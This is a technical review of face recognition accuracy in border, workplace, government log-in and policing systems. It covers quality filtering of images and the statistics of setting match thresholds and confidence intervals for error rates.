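In another test, volunteers walked towards the camera from 100 metres to 3 metres away. Genuine scores rose steadily as they approached, and all four models were almost perfect at close range. With stricter thresholds, the models began to fail at shorter distances. EdgeFace, with 18 million parameters, beat LVFace, with more than 140 million, at every distance. But LVFace had the lower FNMR on zoomed images, so ranking the models on sharp images would have favoured the worse one for small faces.

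The team report how many genuine pairs passed the IJB-C threshold, but not how many impostor pairs did. Tiny probes do not always produce low scores, so an airport would need to measure the FMR on its own distant images before relying on such a threshold.

Better training data can recover some of the lost accuracy. On low-quality surveillance images from IJB-C, adding images of 150 people to the training set cut the FNMR of Chen and colleagues' model from 10.3% to 6.2% at an FMR of 0.1%. For extreme head turns, adding images of the same number of people cut the FNMR only from 11.0% to 10.3%.

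### People and conditions missing from the trials

Volunteers follow instructions, and researchers choose convenient conditions. Komaty and colleagues' volunteers stopped and faced the zoom camera for 5 to 10 seconds, which a traveller in a crowd would not do. Most of them had light skin. The lensless team avoided very cloudy and rainy days. Both DHS rounds used the same three recent phones, so their results cannot show how well the systems work with a cheap or old phone with a scratched lens.

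The GSA study covers more phones and homes, but its results include only people who completed all five checks. Fatima and colleagues note that those who dropped out may have been less comfortable with the technology, so the true rejection rates may be higher. The design could also have raised the measured rates, because participants did not know when a product had rejected them and so had no reason to move to better light and try again, as a customer might.

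None of these selfie trials isolates the effect of darkness. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) reports a September 2024 test in which 634 paid volunteers took selfies on the three phone models from the DHS rounds, and about half of them also took selfies in two controlled lighting conditions. The study tested liveness checks, but researchers could use the same method to measure how much dim light lowers genuine scores on each phone.

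## Records and case reports from systems in use

Systems in service check far more people than any trial, but their operators usually do not know who each person really was. When a border gate turns a traveller away, it may have rejected the right person or stopped an impostor, and both look the same in its log.

Operators also differ in what they count. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-policy clinic, distinguishes the false non-match rate (FNMR) from the operational rejection rate, the share of travellers a border system refers to an officer for any reason. A fault in a passport database can raise the rejection rate even when the software compares faces as well as before.

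### British passport gates

Britain's ePassport gates compare a live image of the traveller with the photograph on the passport's chip. More than 260 million passengers had used them by July 2020, according to *An inspection of ePassport gates*, a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The gates also check the document, search watchlists and look for attempts to fool the camera. A gate opens only if the traveller passes every check, so a referral to an officer does not show that the face comparison failed.

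The government has kept the acceptance and rejection rates private. In 2019 it refused a request for them from the blog Economy Class and Beyond, saying that disclosure could harm crime prevention and immigration control (*Investigation UK ePassport gates some interesting numbers and interesting data withheld*, 2019). The Home Office, the ministry responsible, also did not tell ICIBI's inspectors how it measures the gate supplier's performance. Managers on site lacked good data too, and after visits to Heathrow, Luton and Stansted airports, Neal (2024), in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, recommended giving local teams enough information to spot trends in why gates refer passengers.

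Neal found that one common cause of referrals, unrelated to faces, was old applications for permission to remain in the UK, particularly by EU citizens. Some of these people had since received permission, but were still sent to an officer because their entries in Home Office systems were out of date. Biometric Update's *UK dependence on biographic info causing delays at biometric airport eGates* describes a similar problem with travellers whose names resembled those of wanted criminals. A new passport would not help them, because the name would stay the same.

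If an eGate takes a traveller's photograph and then stays shut, the traveller may wrongly conclude that the face match failed. Officers may not be able to correct the mistake. According to the government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, Border Force may not always explain a referral in detail, for reasons of national security.

The Home Office also counts "control breaches", in which a gate lets someone through in error. ICIBI reports that these are rare and that gate faults cause most of them. The count can include only the errors that somebody notices, so it can miss impostors whose faces score above the threshold.

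During the COVID-19 pandemic, UK passport gates reportedly admitted passengers wearing masks. The Home Office told the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) that it had not identified anyone admitted in error, and the inspectors noted that newer algorithms can reach the match threshold using only the area around the eyes. In NIST's tests, the false match rate (FMR) usually fell slightly when only the probe image showed a mask. The gates may therefore have recognised the right people, so the reports are weak evidence of a security failure.

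### The EU Entry/Exit System

The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors from outside the EU. On a visitor's first trip, border guards record a facial image and usually fingerprints, and on later crossings they check the visitor against those records. It began operating on 12 October 2025 and has officially covered all external borders of 29 European countries since 10 April 2026. The system handled 66 million crossings in its first six months, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. A later count in CDE Almería's *El Sistema de Entrada y Salida está en pleno funcionamiento* exceeds 145 million.

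eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the central system, reported 19,985 refusals of entry between January and March 2026 in its *EES quarterly report Q1 2026* (2026), but the official statistics do not show how often face matching fails.

| Ground for refusing entry | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Purpose and conditions of stay not justified | 7,202 |
| Already stayed three months in a six-month period | 4,353 |
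| Alert in an EU or national database | 3,047 |
| No valid visa or residence permit | 2,657 |
| Insufficient means of subsistence | 1,401 |
| No valid travel document | 635 |
| Considered a public threat | 473 |
| False travel document, visa or permit | 200 |
| Refused to provide biometric data | 17 |

None of these grounds is a failed face match. If the software rejects a genuine traveller, an officer can still confirm their identity from fingerprints or documents, and the traveller enters without appearing in the table. The 17 people in the last row declined to give biometric data rather than trying and failing to give it. The table also does not show whether face comparison exposed any of the false documents. The figures exclude refusals at crossing points that had not yet adopted the system, which was still being rolled out.

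eu-LISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026) puts the availability of the EES at 98.13%, with three critical incidents, and says that a technical limitation prevented the agency from measuring response times. Over the 81 days from launch to the end of 2025, that availability would mean about 36 hours of downtime. EU rules also set targets for matching errors, but these performance indicators do not show whether the system meets them.

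NIST's results give an idea of how much the missing figure matters. The European Commission expects the EES to record about 300 million crossings a year. If each involved one face comparison, the best FNMR in NIST's tests on pairs of border photographs, 0.28%, would produce about 840,000 false rejections a year, and the median, 4.70%, about 14 million. The real number also depends on the threshold, the cameras and how often border guards use fingerprints instead.

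Interviews from before the launch suggest where problems are likely. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights studied nine border crossing points in 2024 and found that guards commonly considered faces harder to capture than fingerprints, for instance when people did not stand still. A shift leader at Rome's Fiumicino airport said that a woman whose veil prevented a face check could keep it on if her fingerprints matched.

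Children under 12 do not give fingerprints, but guards must photograph all children, including babies. These children and people who physically cannot give fingerprints account for the 978,940 fingerprint exemptions in eu-LISA's figures for early 2026. Children's faces change fastest, so some of the hardest face comparisons involve travellers who have no fingerprints to check instead.

The EES is also missing data from some of its busiest places and times. *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that authorities have had to switch the system off when too many travellers arrive. *France-UK travel* (Rowland, 2026) reports that border officers at Dover, Eurotunnel and Eurostar were still not collecting biometrics in summer 2026. Guards are most likely to take hurried photographs, with other people in the background, when checkpoints are crowded. If the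 system is off at those times, any error rate calculated from its records will probably be too low.

Travellers' complaints about the EES often concern equipment other than the face-matching system. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* quotes a travel writer who found that kiosks could take up to five minutes to read a passport, which happens before the face check. The Connexion's *Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints* collects accounts of failed fingerprint scans. Long queues are therefore not evidence that face matching works badly.

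### American borders and airports

Biometric Update's *US customs agency finds its face biometrics program is meeting expectations* reports that US Customs and Border Protection's program had match rates between 98.1% and 99.6%. The figures come from a review by the privacy office of the agency's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. The office found no detectable bias, although people aged 26 to 65 had slightly higher match rates than others.

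The share of travellers without a match, 0.4% to 1.9%, is higher than the 0.13% that the best algorithm missed in NIST's boarding simulation, which also used 1:N search. But the algorithm from NEC, CBP's supplier at the time, missed roughly 1.3% in the simulation, which is within CBP's range. The simulation may have been fairly realistic, but the agreement could also be a coincidence, because CBP's system can fail to match a traveller when its gallery has no photograph of that person.

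A match rate also leaves out people whom the camera never captured. Biometric Update's *A sketchy assessment of US border facial recognition systems* reports on testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. At 32 airports that used the technology for departing passengers, the systems exceeded their accuracy goals but missed the goal of photographing at least 97% of travellers. Some photographs may be missing for reasons unrelated to image quality, such as a busy gate agent letting people board without being photographed.

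The reference photograph also affects match results in deployed systems. Biometric Update's *Internal CBP document shows matches in initial biometric pedestrian border checks* reports that, in an early CBP field test at a land border, document photographs already on file gave better match scores than images taken as people entered the country. Yet EPIC's *Inspector General Report* (2018) quotes a DHS finding that US citizens had the lowest confirmation rate at airports. A possible explanation is that CBP had fewer or older photographs of them than of foreign visitors.

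The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a machine called CAT-2 to check passengers' identities at airport security. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reports that face capture and matching each succeeded more than 99% of the time in tests in 2023 and 2024. The tests used more than 1,600 volunteers rather than passengers. Black volunteers had the lowest matching success rate, at 98%.

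The same DHS review covered CBP's Global Entry portals, where, according to MeriTalk, matching succeeded for 97% of people aged 18 to 30 and more than 99% of people in other age groups. It also covered a prototype for TSA PreCheck, a faster security lane, which had more trouble taking the photograph, with capture rates between 88% and 97%.

The next table compares the records with NIST's simulation.

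| System | Who counted | What counted as a failure | Failure rate | True identity known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British passport gates | Home Office | Referral for any reason | Withheld in 2019 | Only if an officer establishes it |
| Entry/Exit System | eu-LISA | Refusal of entry, by legal ground | No rate for face matching | Only if an officer establishes it |
| CBP checks | DHS privacy office | No match for a traveller | 0.4% to 1.9% | Presumed from travel documents |
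| CAT-2 | DHS researchers | No match for a volunteer | Under 1% overall, 2% for Black volunteers | Yes |
| Boarding simulation | NIST | No match for a stored photograph | 0.13% for the best algorithm | Yes, from government records |

CBP's match rates also come without a false match rate (FMR). An operator can raise its match rate by lowering the threshold, and if nobody knows the travellers' true identities, every false match counts as a success.

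### Work apps and government log-ins

Companies that check selfies can have even less independent information about their users than a border officer holding a passport. A British case shows how hard it can be to establish what went wrong.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Oxfordshire, worked for Uber Eats, which asked him for selfies through its app to confirm that nobody else was using his account. In 2021 Uber removed him from the app and told him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs. He brought a discrimination claim, funded by Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and the App Drivers and Couriers Union. The Commission announced in 2024 that he had received a financial settlement. Uber denied that automated face verification had caused him to lose access and said that its checks included human review.

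Manjang lost work, and Uber blamed his photographs in a message to him. Any further explanation is inference, because poor light, an unsuitable reference photograph, a badly chosen threshold or a human reviewer's mistake could each have led to the same message. The parties settled before a tribunal could rule on how the software had performed.

Greg Fiumara's rejections at the airport kiosks are easier to interpret. He knew the passport was his, so the rejections were errors. Lighting is a likely cause, although the kiosks may have differed in other ways.

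Government log-ins have the same problem with unknown identities. GSA's study of remote identity checks could treat every rejection as an error because the researchers had recruited genuine participants. An agency running a live service cannot, because some of its applicants are fraudsters who should be rejected.

Retries complicate the count further. Suppose 1,000 genuine users try to log in and 50 fail on the first attempt. Of those, 30 try again and succeed, and 20 give up. The service could describe the result in three ways.

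| What the service counts | Calculation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 50 of 1,030 | 4.9% |
| People who never got in | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Failures among people who finished | 0 of 980 | 0% |

All three figures are correct, but only the second shows how many people the service turned away. To calculate it, the service has to link attempts by the same person and keep records of people who gave up. Those people may have the oldest phones or the worst light, so leaving them out could make the remaining images look better than the full set the system received.

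False matches are even harder to count. Impostors do not report them, and victims may not know that someone opened an account in their name. Even if a victim finds out, the company may have the only record of the selfie, the score and the threshold.

Complaints are a skewed sample. People locked out of their work have a strong motive to complain, especially if a union or regulator will support them, while someone who fails to unlock a phone usually types a passcode and forgets about it. Complaints can reveal a kind of failure that tests missed, but they cannot show how common it is.

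### Police and shop searches

The best-known face recognition failures come from 1:N searches, which have sources of error that 1:1 checks lack. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after software matched a surveillance image to a photograph of him. Canmetin and colleagues report that police later attributed the mistake to the image's poor quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reproduces the two pictures and notes that people also find it hard to tell whether the pictures show the same man.

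The image was visibly poor, but it is an inference that a sharper one would have prevented the arrest. A 1:N search can return the most similar faces in its gallery even when the person in the probe is not there, in which case every candidate is wrong. A detective must then decide whether a candidate is only a lead or enough for an arrest. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, October 2026) describes police who treated such candidates as probable cause. In a 1:1 check, by contrast, the user has already claimed an identity, and a false non-match usually leads to a retry or a manual check.

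The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Its system wrongly flagged customers, and staff confronted them, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl. US regulators later banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Rite Aid used low-quality images, trained its staff badly and placed the system mainly in neighbourhoods where most residents were not white. False alerts were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

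Poor images on both sides of a comparison could explain some of Rite Aid's false matches, because two unrecognisable faces often got a high score in the clustering experiments. But Rite Aid's choice of stores determined who faced the risk, and its staff responded to wrong alerts by searching people or expelling them. A bank could have the same kind of poor images without those consequences, so neither case can be used to estimate errors in verification.

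The number of known cases does not give an error rate for police searches either. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Calculating a rate would require the total number of searches and a way to find people who never learned that software had led police to them. Even a field trial with a complete list of alerts may measure something other than an FMR. An independent review of live face recognition trials in London could confirm only eight of 42 matches, but an FMR would also count the comparisons that raised no alert, possibly many thousands.

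## Filtering inputs before matching

A service can check each image before comparing faces and ask for another if the quality is too low. This can prevent false non-matches, because a poor probe usually scores low against a clear reference, and false matches, because poor images of two strangers can score high. But a filter rejects some images that would have matched correctly, so its value depends on how well it predicts matching errors and on what the service asks people to do after a rejection.

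### From finding a face to an overall score

ISO/IEC 29794-5 (ISO/IEC, 2025) is the international standard for measuring face image quality. It divides its measures into measures of the capture, such as exposure and sharpness, and measures of the person, such as head pose and closed eyes. It also defines a single overall score and gives guidance on using the measures in sequence.

NIST tests software that makes these measurements. In its first report on the subject, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023), NIST established the true values by placing cameras at known angles, measuring features by hand, and adding known amounts of blur or exposure error to good photographs. The test sets ranged from 30 images for occlusion to 12,000 for tilted heads.

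Filtering typically starts by finding the face, because every later check depends on its location. On 92 border photographs, the eight algorithms in the 2023 report missed between 2.5% and 83% of the faces, partly because developers often set their software to ignore small faces in the background. The algorithm that missed the fewest also reported about 0.4 faces per image that weren't there. The developer's next version reported no false faces but missed 9.9% of the real ones.

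The software then measures head size and the distance between the centres of the eyes to determine how many pixels cover the face. An enlarged, blurry picture can still have many pixels but little detail. Yang and colleagues also found that blur made the measured eye distance less accurate, so blur that should fail one check can also distort this one.

Head pose has three angles, for turning sideways, nodding and tilting. The algorithms measured tilt accurately, with median errors of 1.2° to 2.0°. When people turned their heads to look at a target, the median error was between 5.6° and 15.9°, depending on the algorithm. A service that used one of these algorithms to reject faces turned more than 10° would have wrongly accepted or rejected many faces near that limit.

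The standard separately measures underexposure, overexposure, how evenly light falls on the face, and dynamic range (the spread between dark and bright areas). *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)* (Yang, 2025) expresses blur as a fraction of the distance between the eyes. A 4-pixel blur is 1% of that distance if the eyes are 400 pixels apart, and 4% if they are 100 pixels apart. In Yang's preliminary results, genuine scores fell as this fraction rose from 0 to 4%.

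The occlusion check tests whether anything hides part of the face. According to eu-LISA's FAQ, *OFIQ*, spectacle frames, strong reflections and dark lenses count as occlusion, but clear lenses and beards do not.

OFIQ (Open Source Face Image Quality), developed by BSI, the German information security office, is free software that implements all the standard's measures. BSI's *Open Source Face Image Quality 1.0 (OFIQ 1.0)* explains that the team chose the algorithms by testing how accurately each one measured its target and, where a fault might affect matching, whether discarding low-scoring images reduced matching errors. The overall score runs from 0 to 100. *Optimizing Image Preparation and Compression for Face Recognition within 1024 Bytes* (2026) notes that this score builds on MagFace, the model that links an embedding's length to image quality.

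The standard does not set pass thresholds. eu-LISA says the right threshold depends on the system and its use, and that a separate ISO/IEC report will recommend values. eu-LISA describes three uses for OFIQ: checking a reference photograph for an identity document, checking an image for a database, and checking a probe just before a comparison. It makes sense to be stricter with references than with probes, because a document may last ten years and a poor photograph can spoil every comparison made with it.

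OFIQ has its origins in border control. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) describes "Facial Metrics for EES", a project to publish open software for checking face images, particularly at borders. As of January 2026, however, eu-LISA had not yet connected OFIQ to the biometric systems it runs, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

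### How software learns to score quality

A sharp photograph of a face in profile can look excellent but is often hard to match, so developers try to predict how useful an image will be to a face model. Two well-known methods, SER-FIQ and CR-FIQA, make this prediction using the model itself, without human ratings of image quality.

SER-FIQ tests whether an embedding stays stable when parts of the network are missing. It uses dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units. Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *SER-FIQ*, calculate the score in three steps:

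1. The network processes the same image 100 times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time.
2. The software measures the distance between every pair of the 100 embeddings.
3. It converts those distances into a score q between 0 and 1.

The formula is

q = 2 / (1 + e^D), with D = (2/m²) × Σ d(x_i, x_j)

Here m is the number of embeddings, d is the distance between two of them, and the sum includes each pair once. With 100 embeddings, D is almost exactly the average distance. If all the embeddings are identical, D is 0 and q is 1. If D is 0.5, q is about 0.76, and if D is 1, q is about 0.54.

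Only the network's last layers need to run 100 times, so the method is fast. Terhörst and colleagues compared it with six other methods on LFW and Adience, another collection of everyday photographs, and it did best in most of the tests. It worked especially well when the score came from the same network that did the matching, because the score then reflected that network's weaknesses. But a network could give an unusual image nearly the same wrong embedding all 100 times, and the image would still get a high score.

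CR-FIQA predicts how easily a model can classify an image. Boutros, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *CR-FIQA*, start from ArcFace's class centres. For each training image, they calculate

CR = cos θ_own / (cos θ_nearest + 1 + ε)

where θ_own is the angle to the right person's centre, θ_nearest is the angle to the closest wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An image 40° from its own centre and 70° from the nearest other has a ratio of 0.77 / 1.34, or about 0.57. An image that lies 65° from its own centre and 60° from another has a ratio of about 0.28.

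A new customer has no class centre, so a service cannot calculate this ratio for a selfie. Boutros and colleagues therefore add a small layer that takes an embedding and predicts its ratio. The network and the new layer train together on the loss

L = L_ArcFace + 10 × L_CR

where L_CR grows with the difference between the predicted ratio and the actual one. After training, the layer's prediction serves as the quality score for any new image.

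To check that the ratio measures usefulness, the team calculated it for half a million training images and matched those images with a different network. The false non-match rate (FNMR) fell quickly as they discarded images with low ratios. Closeness to the wrong centre was a poor measure on its own. The predicted scores also outperformed earlier methods across eight test sets and four face models.

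### Poor images and unfamiliar images

Quality scores estimate whether an image will match. Software can also estimate whether an image resembles the model's training images, for instance with Ben-David and colleagues' classifier for telling old images from new ones. The two estimates can disagree. Near-infrared and thermal images both differed from EdgeFace's training images, but EdgeFace had serious trouble only with the thermal ones. A blurred selfie from an ordinary phone may closely resemble the training images and still be useless for matching.

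The two results call for different responses. The user can retake a blurred image of a familiar kind, but if every image from a new camera is unfamiliar, retaking the photograph with that camera will not help, and the operator needs to test the face model on images from it. Quality scores may also be unreliable on such images, because the scoring software was trained on familiar ones.

### Error-versus-discard curves

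Testers judge quality scores with an error-versus-discard curve. They choose a threshold, compare a set of genuine pairs and calculate the false non-match rate (FNMR). Then they discard the images with the lowest quality scores, a few at a time, and recalculate the FNMR for the rest. The curve falls steeply if the scores predict errors well and stays roughly flat if they are no better than chance.

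Yang illustrates the method with eight genuine pairs, three of which fail to match. The probes in the failed pairs have quality scores of 27, 32 and 74.

| Probes discarded | Quality score of the last one discarded | Failures among the rest | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 of 8 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 27 | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 29 | 2 of 6 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 32 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 74 | 0 of 2 | 0% |

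The second discard raises the FNMR because the probe with a quality score of 29 had matched well. With these scores, removing all three failures means discarding six of the eight probes, whereas perfect scores would have required only three discards.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* applies the method to border photographs. NIST combines the results of 15 accurate face recognition algorithms and sets a threshold that gives an FNMR of 1%. It then discards the worst 1% or 5% of the images, and discarding 1% could in theory remove every error. A harder test uses kiosk photographs and discards 20%.

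According to Daon's *Ranked #1 for FATE by NIST*, the company's algorithm led 56 entries in one of the tests in August 2025. Discarding the worst 5% of images cut the FNMR from 1% to 0.30%. Out of 10,000 genuine pairs, 100 would fail without the filter. With it, the system would discard 500 images, and about 28 of the remaining 9,500 pairs would fail. The filter would prevent about 70 failures but also discard about 430 images that would have matched.

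The filter isn't worth using on probes, because about 530 people would need another attempt with it, compared with 100 without it. It may be worth using on reference photographs, since taking one more photograph at the passport office can prevent years of failures.

Image quality algorithms have improved slowly. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests* reports that some of the best algorithms in September 2025 were already several years old. NIST finds that quality algorithms are better at picking out the very worst images. The relative gain from filtering is larger when the starting false non-match rate (FNMR) is 0.5% than when it is 5%.

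Wayman (2022), in slides for the US Office of Biometric Identity Management, lists the assumptions behind the curve, including that a service is allowed to discard images and that the false match rate (FMR) either doesn't matter or doesn't depend on quality. However, Grother (2021) points out that quality problems such as overexposure cause some false matches. A filter that removed those images would make a system safer, but a curve based on the FNMR would not show the improvement.

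Researchers working with the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested OFIQ's overall score with 16 commercial face recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had scored very low, and that filtering by the score did not substantially reduce errors. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher who presented OFIQ to its user group, replied that the size of the data set and the choice of systems made the study less relevant to the group's aims.

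The DHS and NIST results may both be right. NIST deliberately sets a threshold at which 1% of pairs fail, using photographs from busy border posts. If a system already matches nearly everyone, a filter has few errors left to prevent, and most of the images it rejects would have matched. A bank therefore needs a curve for its own face model and customers' images.

### Counting the people a filter turns away

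Accuracy on accepted images can look excellent because a system has rejected all the difficult ones. Kang and colleagues show this in their tests of three commercial face recognition services on corrupted LFW photographs. They report the share of samples that each service rejected, its accuracy on the rest, and the share of all samples that it handled correctly:

correct among all = (1 − rejection rate) × accuracy on accepted samples

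The table gives the results for Gaussian noise, averaged over five severities.

| Service | Rejected | Correct among accepted | Correct among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 89.96% | 99.17% | 9.95% |
| iFLYTEK | 71.75% | 91.65% | 25.89% |
| Tencent | 48.87% | 95.94% | 49.05% |

Aliyun has the highest accuracy on accepted samples and the lowest on all samples. It rejected nine in ten samples, but a buyer who saw only the accuracy on accepted samples (the middle column) would choose it. With salt-and-pepper noise, Aliyun rejected every sample, so its accuracy on accepted samples is undefined.

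Other corruptions caused fewer problems. With motion blur, Aliyun rejected 4% of samples and was right on 95% of all samples. Across all 20 corruptions, Aliyun rejected an average of 35% and was right on 64%, while Tencent rejected 20% and was right on 79%.

The last column does not measure security, because half of LFW's pairs are impostor pairs, and a service that refuses to compare an impostor pair lets no one in. Refusals mainly harm genuine customers, who cannot finish the check.

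The services often returned "No face detected", so many of the rejections probably came from a failed detector rather than a deliberate quality check. Many of the noisy images were still identifiable. The openly available ArcFace model was right on 93% of pairs with the same type of noise, although it did not have to detect the faces first. A better detector might therefore have made many of the rejected samples usable.

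### After a rejection

The most useful response is specific advice. In Yang's example of a passport photograph, the software measures a head turned by 20°, a slightly open mouth, an uneven background and a pair of glasses. It then tells the person to face forward, close their mouth, change the background and remove the glasses. An overall score cannot provide this advice because it does not identify the fault. Busch notes in *Face Image Quality Assessment* that the individual measures can also guide an attendant taking the photograph.

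Advice on image quality works best while the person is still in front of the camera. ISO/IEC warns that if a remote server checks the photograph later, replacing it may take hours or days and require another visit. OFIQ can run on Android phones and iPhones, so an app could check the image immediately.

Taking another photograph helps only if the cause of the fault changes. Grother (2021) separates faults in a person's behavior from faults in the camera or the site, which tend to persist. A person who blinked can open their eyes for the next picture, but an out-of-focus camera will blur that one too.

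There is little evidence on retries. The DHS study of OFIQ found that, in some cases, retaking photos took extra time and resources without significantly improving their quality. Biometric Update's report does not give the share of people who matched on a second attempt, which a service would need to decide how many attempts to offer. More attempts also give impostors more chances. If the FMR were 1 in 10,000 and attempts were independent, an impostor with five attempts would succeed about 5 times in 10,000.

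A camera can instead record several frames and keep the best one, without making the user start again. The DHS researchers suggested that OFIQ could be useful for this, though it did little as a filter. Choosing the best frame is easier than setting a pass mark because the score only has to rank images of the same person in the same place. This can avoid a blink or brief motion blur, but it can't correct bad lighting that affects every frame.

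Some people will fail however often they try, and they need another way to prove who they are. NIST suggests that a system could switch to another biometric, such as a fingerprint, when the quality score is low. A bank could ask the customer to visit a branch or speak to staff. A reviewer who sees only the same poor selfie may do no better than the software, so reviewers should be able to ask for a new picture or other evidence.

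### When the filter itself fails

A quality check can fail in the same conditions as a face model, so it may be less reliable on the images that most need checking. Yang reports that quality algorithms did worse on kiosk photographs than on ordinary border photographs.

Checks can also reject some groups more often than others. In 2020, the BBC tested the British government's online passport photo checker and found that it rejected photos of dark-skinned women more than twice as often as those of light-skinned men.

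Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures*, ran all of OFIQ's measures on four collections of photographs and compared the results by age, gender and skin tone. Most measures, including the overall score, showed no clear differences. However, dynamic range and luminance mean, which assesses average brightness, gave lower values for people with darker skin.

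A service that required every measure to pass could therefore reject more dark-skinned people than one that used only the overall score. Kabbani and colleagues compared the spread of scores without setting pass marks, so their results do not show how many more would be rejected. The gap was widest in a collection of only 19 people, though it also appeared in two larger ones. eu-LISA acknowledges that skin colour affects the exposure measures and says that developers are working on replacement measures for OFIQ 2, which they plan to release in 2027.

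The advice that follows such a rejection can be useless. If the software treats dark skin as poor lighting, a person who moves to a brighter room may fail again or get an overexposed picture.

Some quality checks reject images for features that hardly affect matching. 3DiVi's review of its own system, the *BAF Session Intelligence Report* (2026), includes 75 images that failed a quality check but looked normal to human reviewers. Of these, 69 failed the check for glasses and six the check for face size. Passport rules often forbid glasses, but a probe does not have to meet those rules. When Kang and colleagues digitally added glasses and a fringe to LFW photographs, AdaFace was still right on 99.3% of pairs. A service could drop the glasses check for probes, or reject only glasses that hide the eyes, after confirming that its own face model is equally accurate on faces with glasses.

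## Setting the threshold when conditions vary

An image that passes a quality check can still differ from the images a developer used to choose the threshold, so the threshold may be too strict or too loose for it.

### The threshold as a quantile

To meet a target false match rate (FMR) of α, a developer sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of the impostor scores, the value that only a share α of them reach:

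T = Q_impostor(1 − α)

With a million impostor pairs and a target false match rate of 0.01%, the threshold T is the 100th-highest impostor score. T depends only on the impostor scores, and the genuine scores then determine the false non-match rate (FNMR) at that threshold.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires face verification in the Entry/Exit System (EES) to have an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000. It also requires at least 120 pixels between the eyes in live images, about three times the average in NIST's border photographs, so the limits apply to good pictures. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* allow about the same FNMR at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, which is five times stricter. An FMR of 1 in 10,000 is becoming common. NIST's earlier limit for log-ins was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication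 accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), an industry certification standard, added 1 in 10,000 as a level that vendors can declare for themselves.

### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a system's true FMR is p and a tester tries n independent impostor pairs. The chance of seeing no false match is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an FMR above p with 95% confidence, the tester needs this chance to be 5% or less:

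(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 0.01%, n is 29,956, so the test needs about 30,000 pairs without an error. The EES limit of 0.05% needs about 6,000, and a limit of one in a million needs about 3 million. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024) shows that drafts of the standard had sections on it by 2017. If the test produces one false match, the 0.01% limit needs about 47,000 pairs, and if it produces two, about 63,000.

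A good system can easily fail a test this small. If its true FMR were half the limit, it would get through 30,000 pairs without a false match only 22% of the time, and at a tenth of the limit, only 74% of the time.

Choosing a threshold from 30,000 pairs is also imprecise. For a target of 0.01%, the threshold is the third-highest impostor score, and the true FMR at that score could plausibly be between 0.002% and 0.024%. With a million independent pairs, the range narrows to between 0.008% and 0.012%.

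### Pairs that share a person

Testers can form 30,625 impostor pairs from only 50 people with five photographs each, but each person appears in 1,225 of those pairs. If the model places one man's face unusually close to other people's, he may cause dozens of false matches that would not occur in a different group of 50 without him.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out how much this matters. With G people and the same number of photographs of each, the variance of the measured FMR is

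Var = [2 / (G(G − 1))] × Var(Y₁₂) + [4(G − 2) / (G(G − 1))] × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

Y₁₂ is the share of comparisons between persons 1 and 2 that the system wrongly accepts, and Y₁₃ is the same share for persons 1 and 3. Their covariance is positive if someone who falsely matches one stranger is more likely to falsely match another.

The covariance has 2(G − 2) times the weight of the first term, or 96 times for 50 people. A correlation of just 0.01 between Y₁₂ and Y₁₃ would almost double the variance. With 1,000 people, the same correlation would make the variance 21 times what a tester would calculate by assuming that different pairs are independent. Adding people still makes the estimate more precise, but it also increases the factor by which the tester underestimates the variance.

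Fogliato and colleagues recommend replacing the number of pairs with an effective sample size:

N* = FMR × (1 − FMR) / Var

They then use N* in a Wilson confidence interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when error rates are close to zero. They never let N* fall below G/2, the number of pairs that G people can form if nobody appears twice. For 50 people, that minimum is 25. A tester would need 60,000 people to get 30,000 pairs with no person in common.

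In simulations with 50 people, this was the only method that stayed close to the stated 95% confidence at every error rate. Ignoring the overlap made the intervals too narrow, which in one example would have led a buyer to prefer one of two equally accurate algorithms. Two resampling methods often used in face recognition research also gave FMR intervals that were too narrow.

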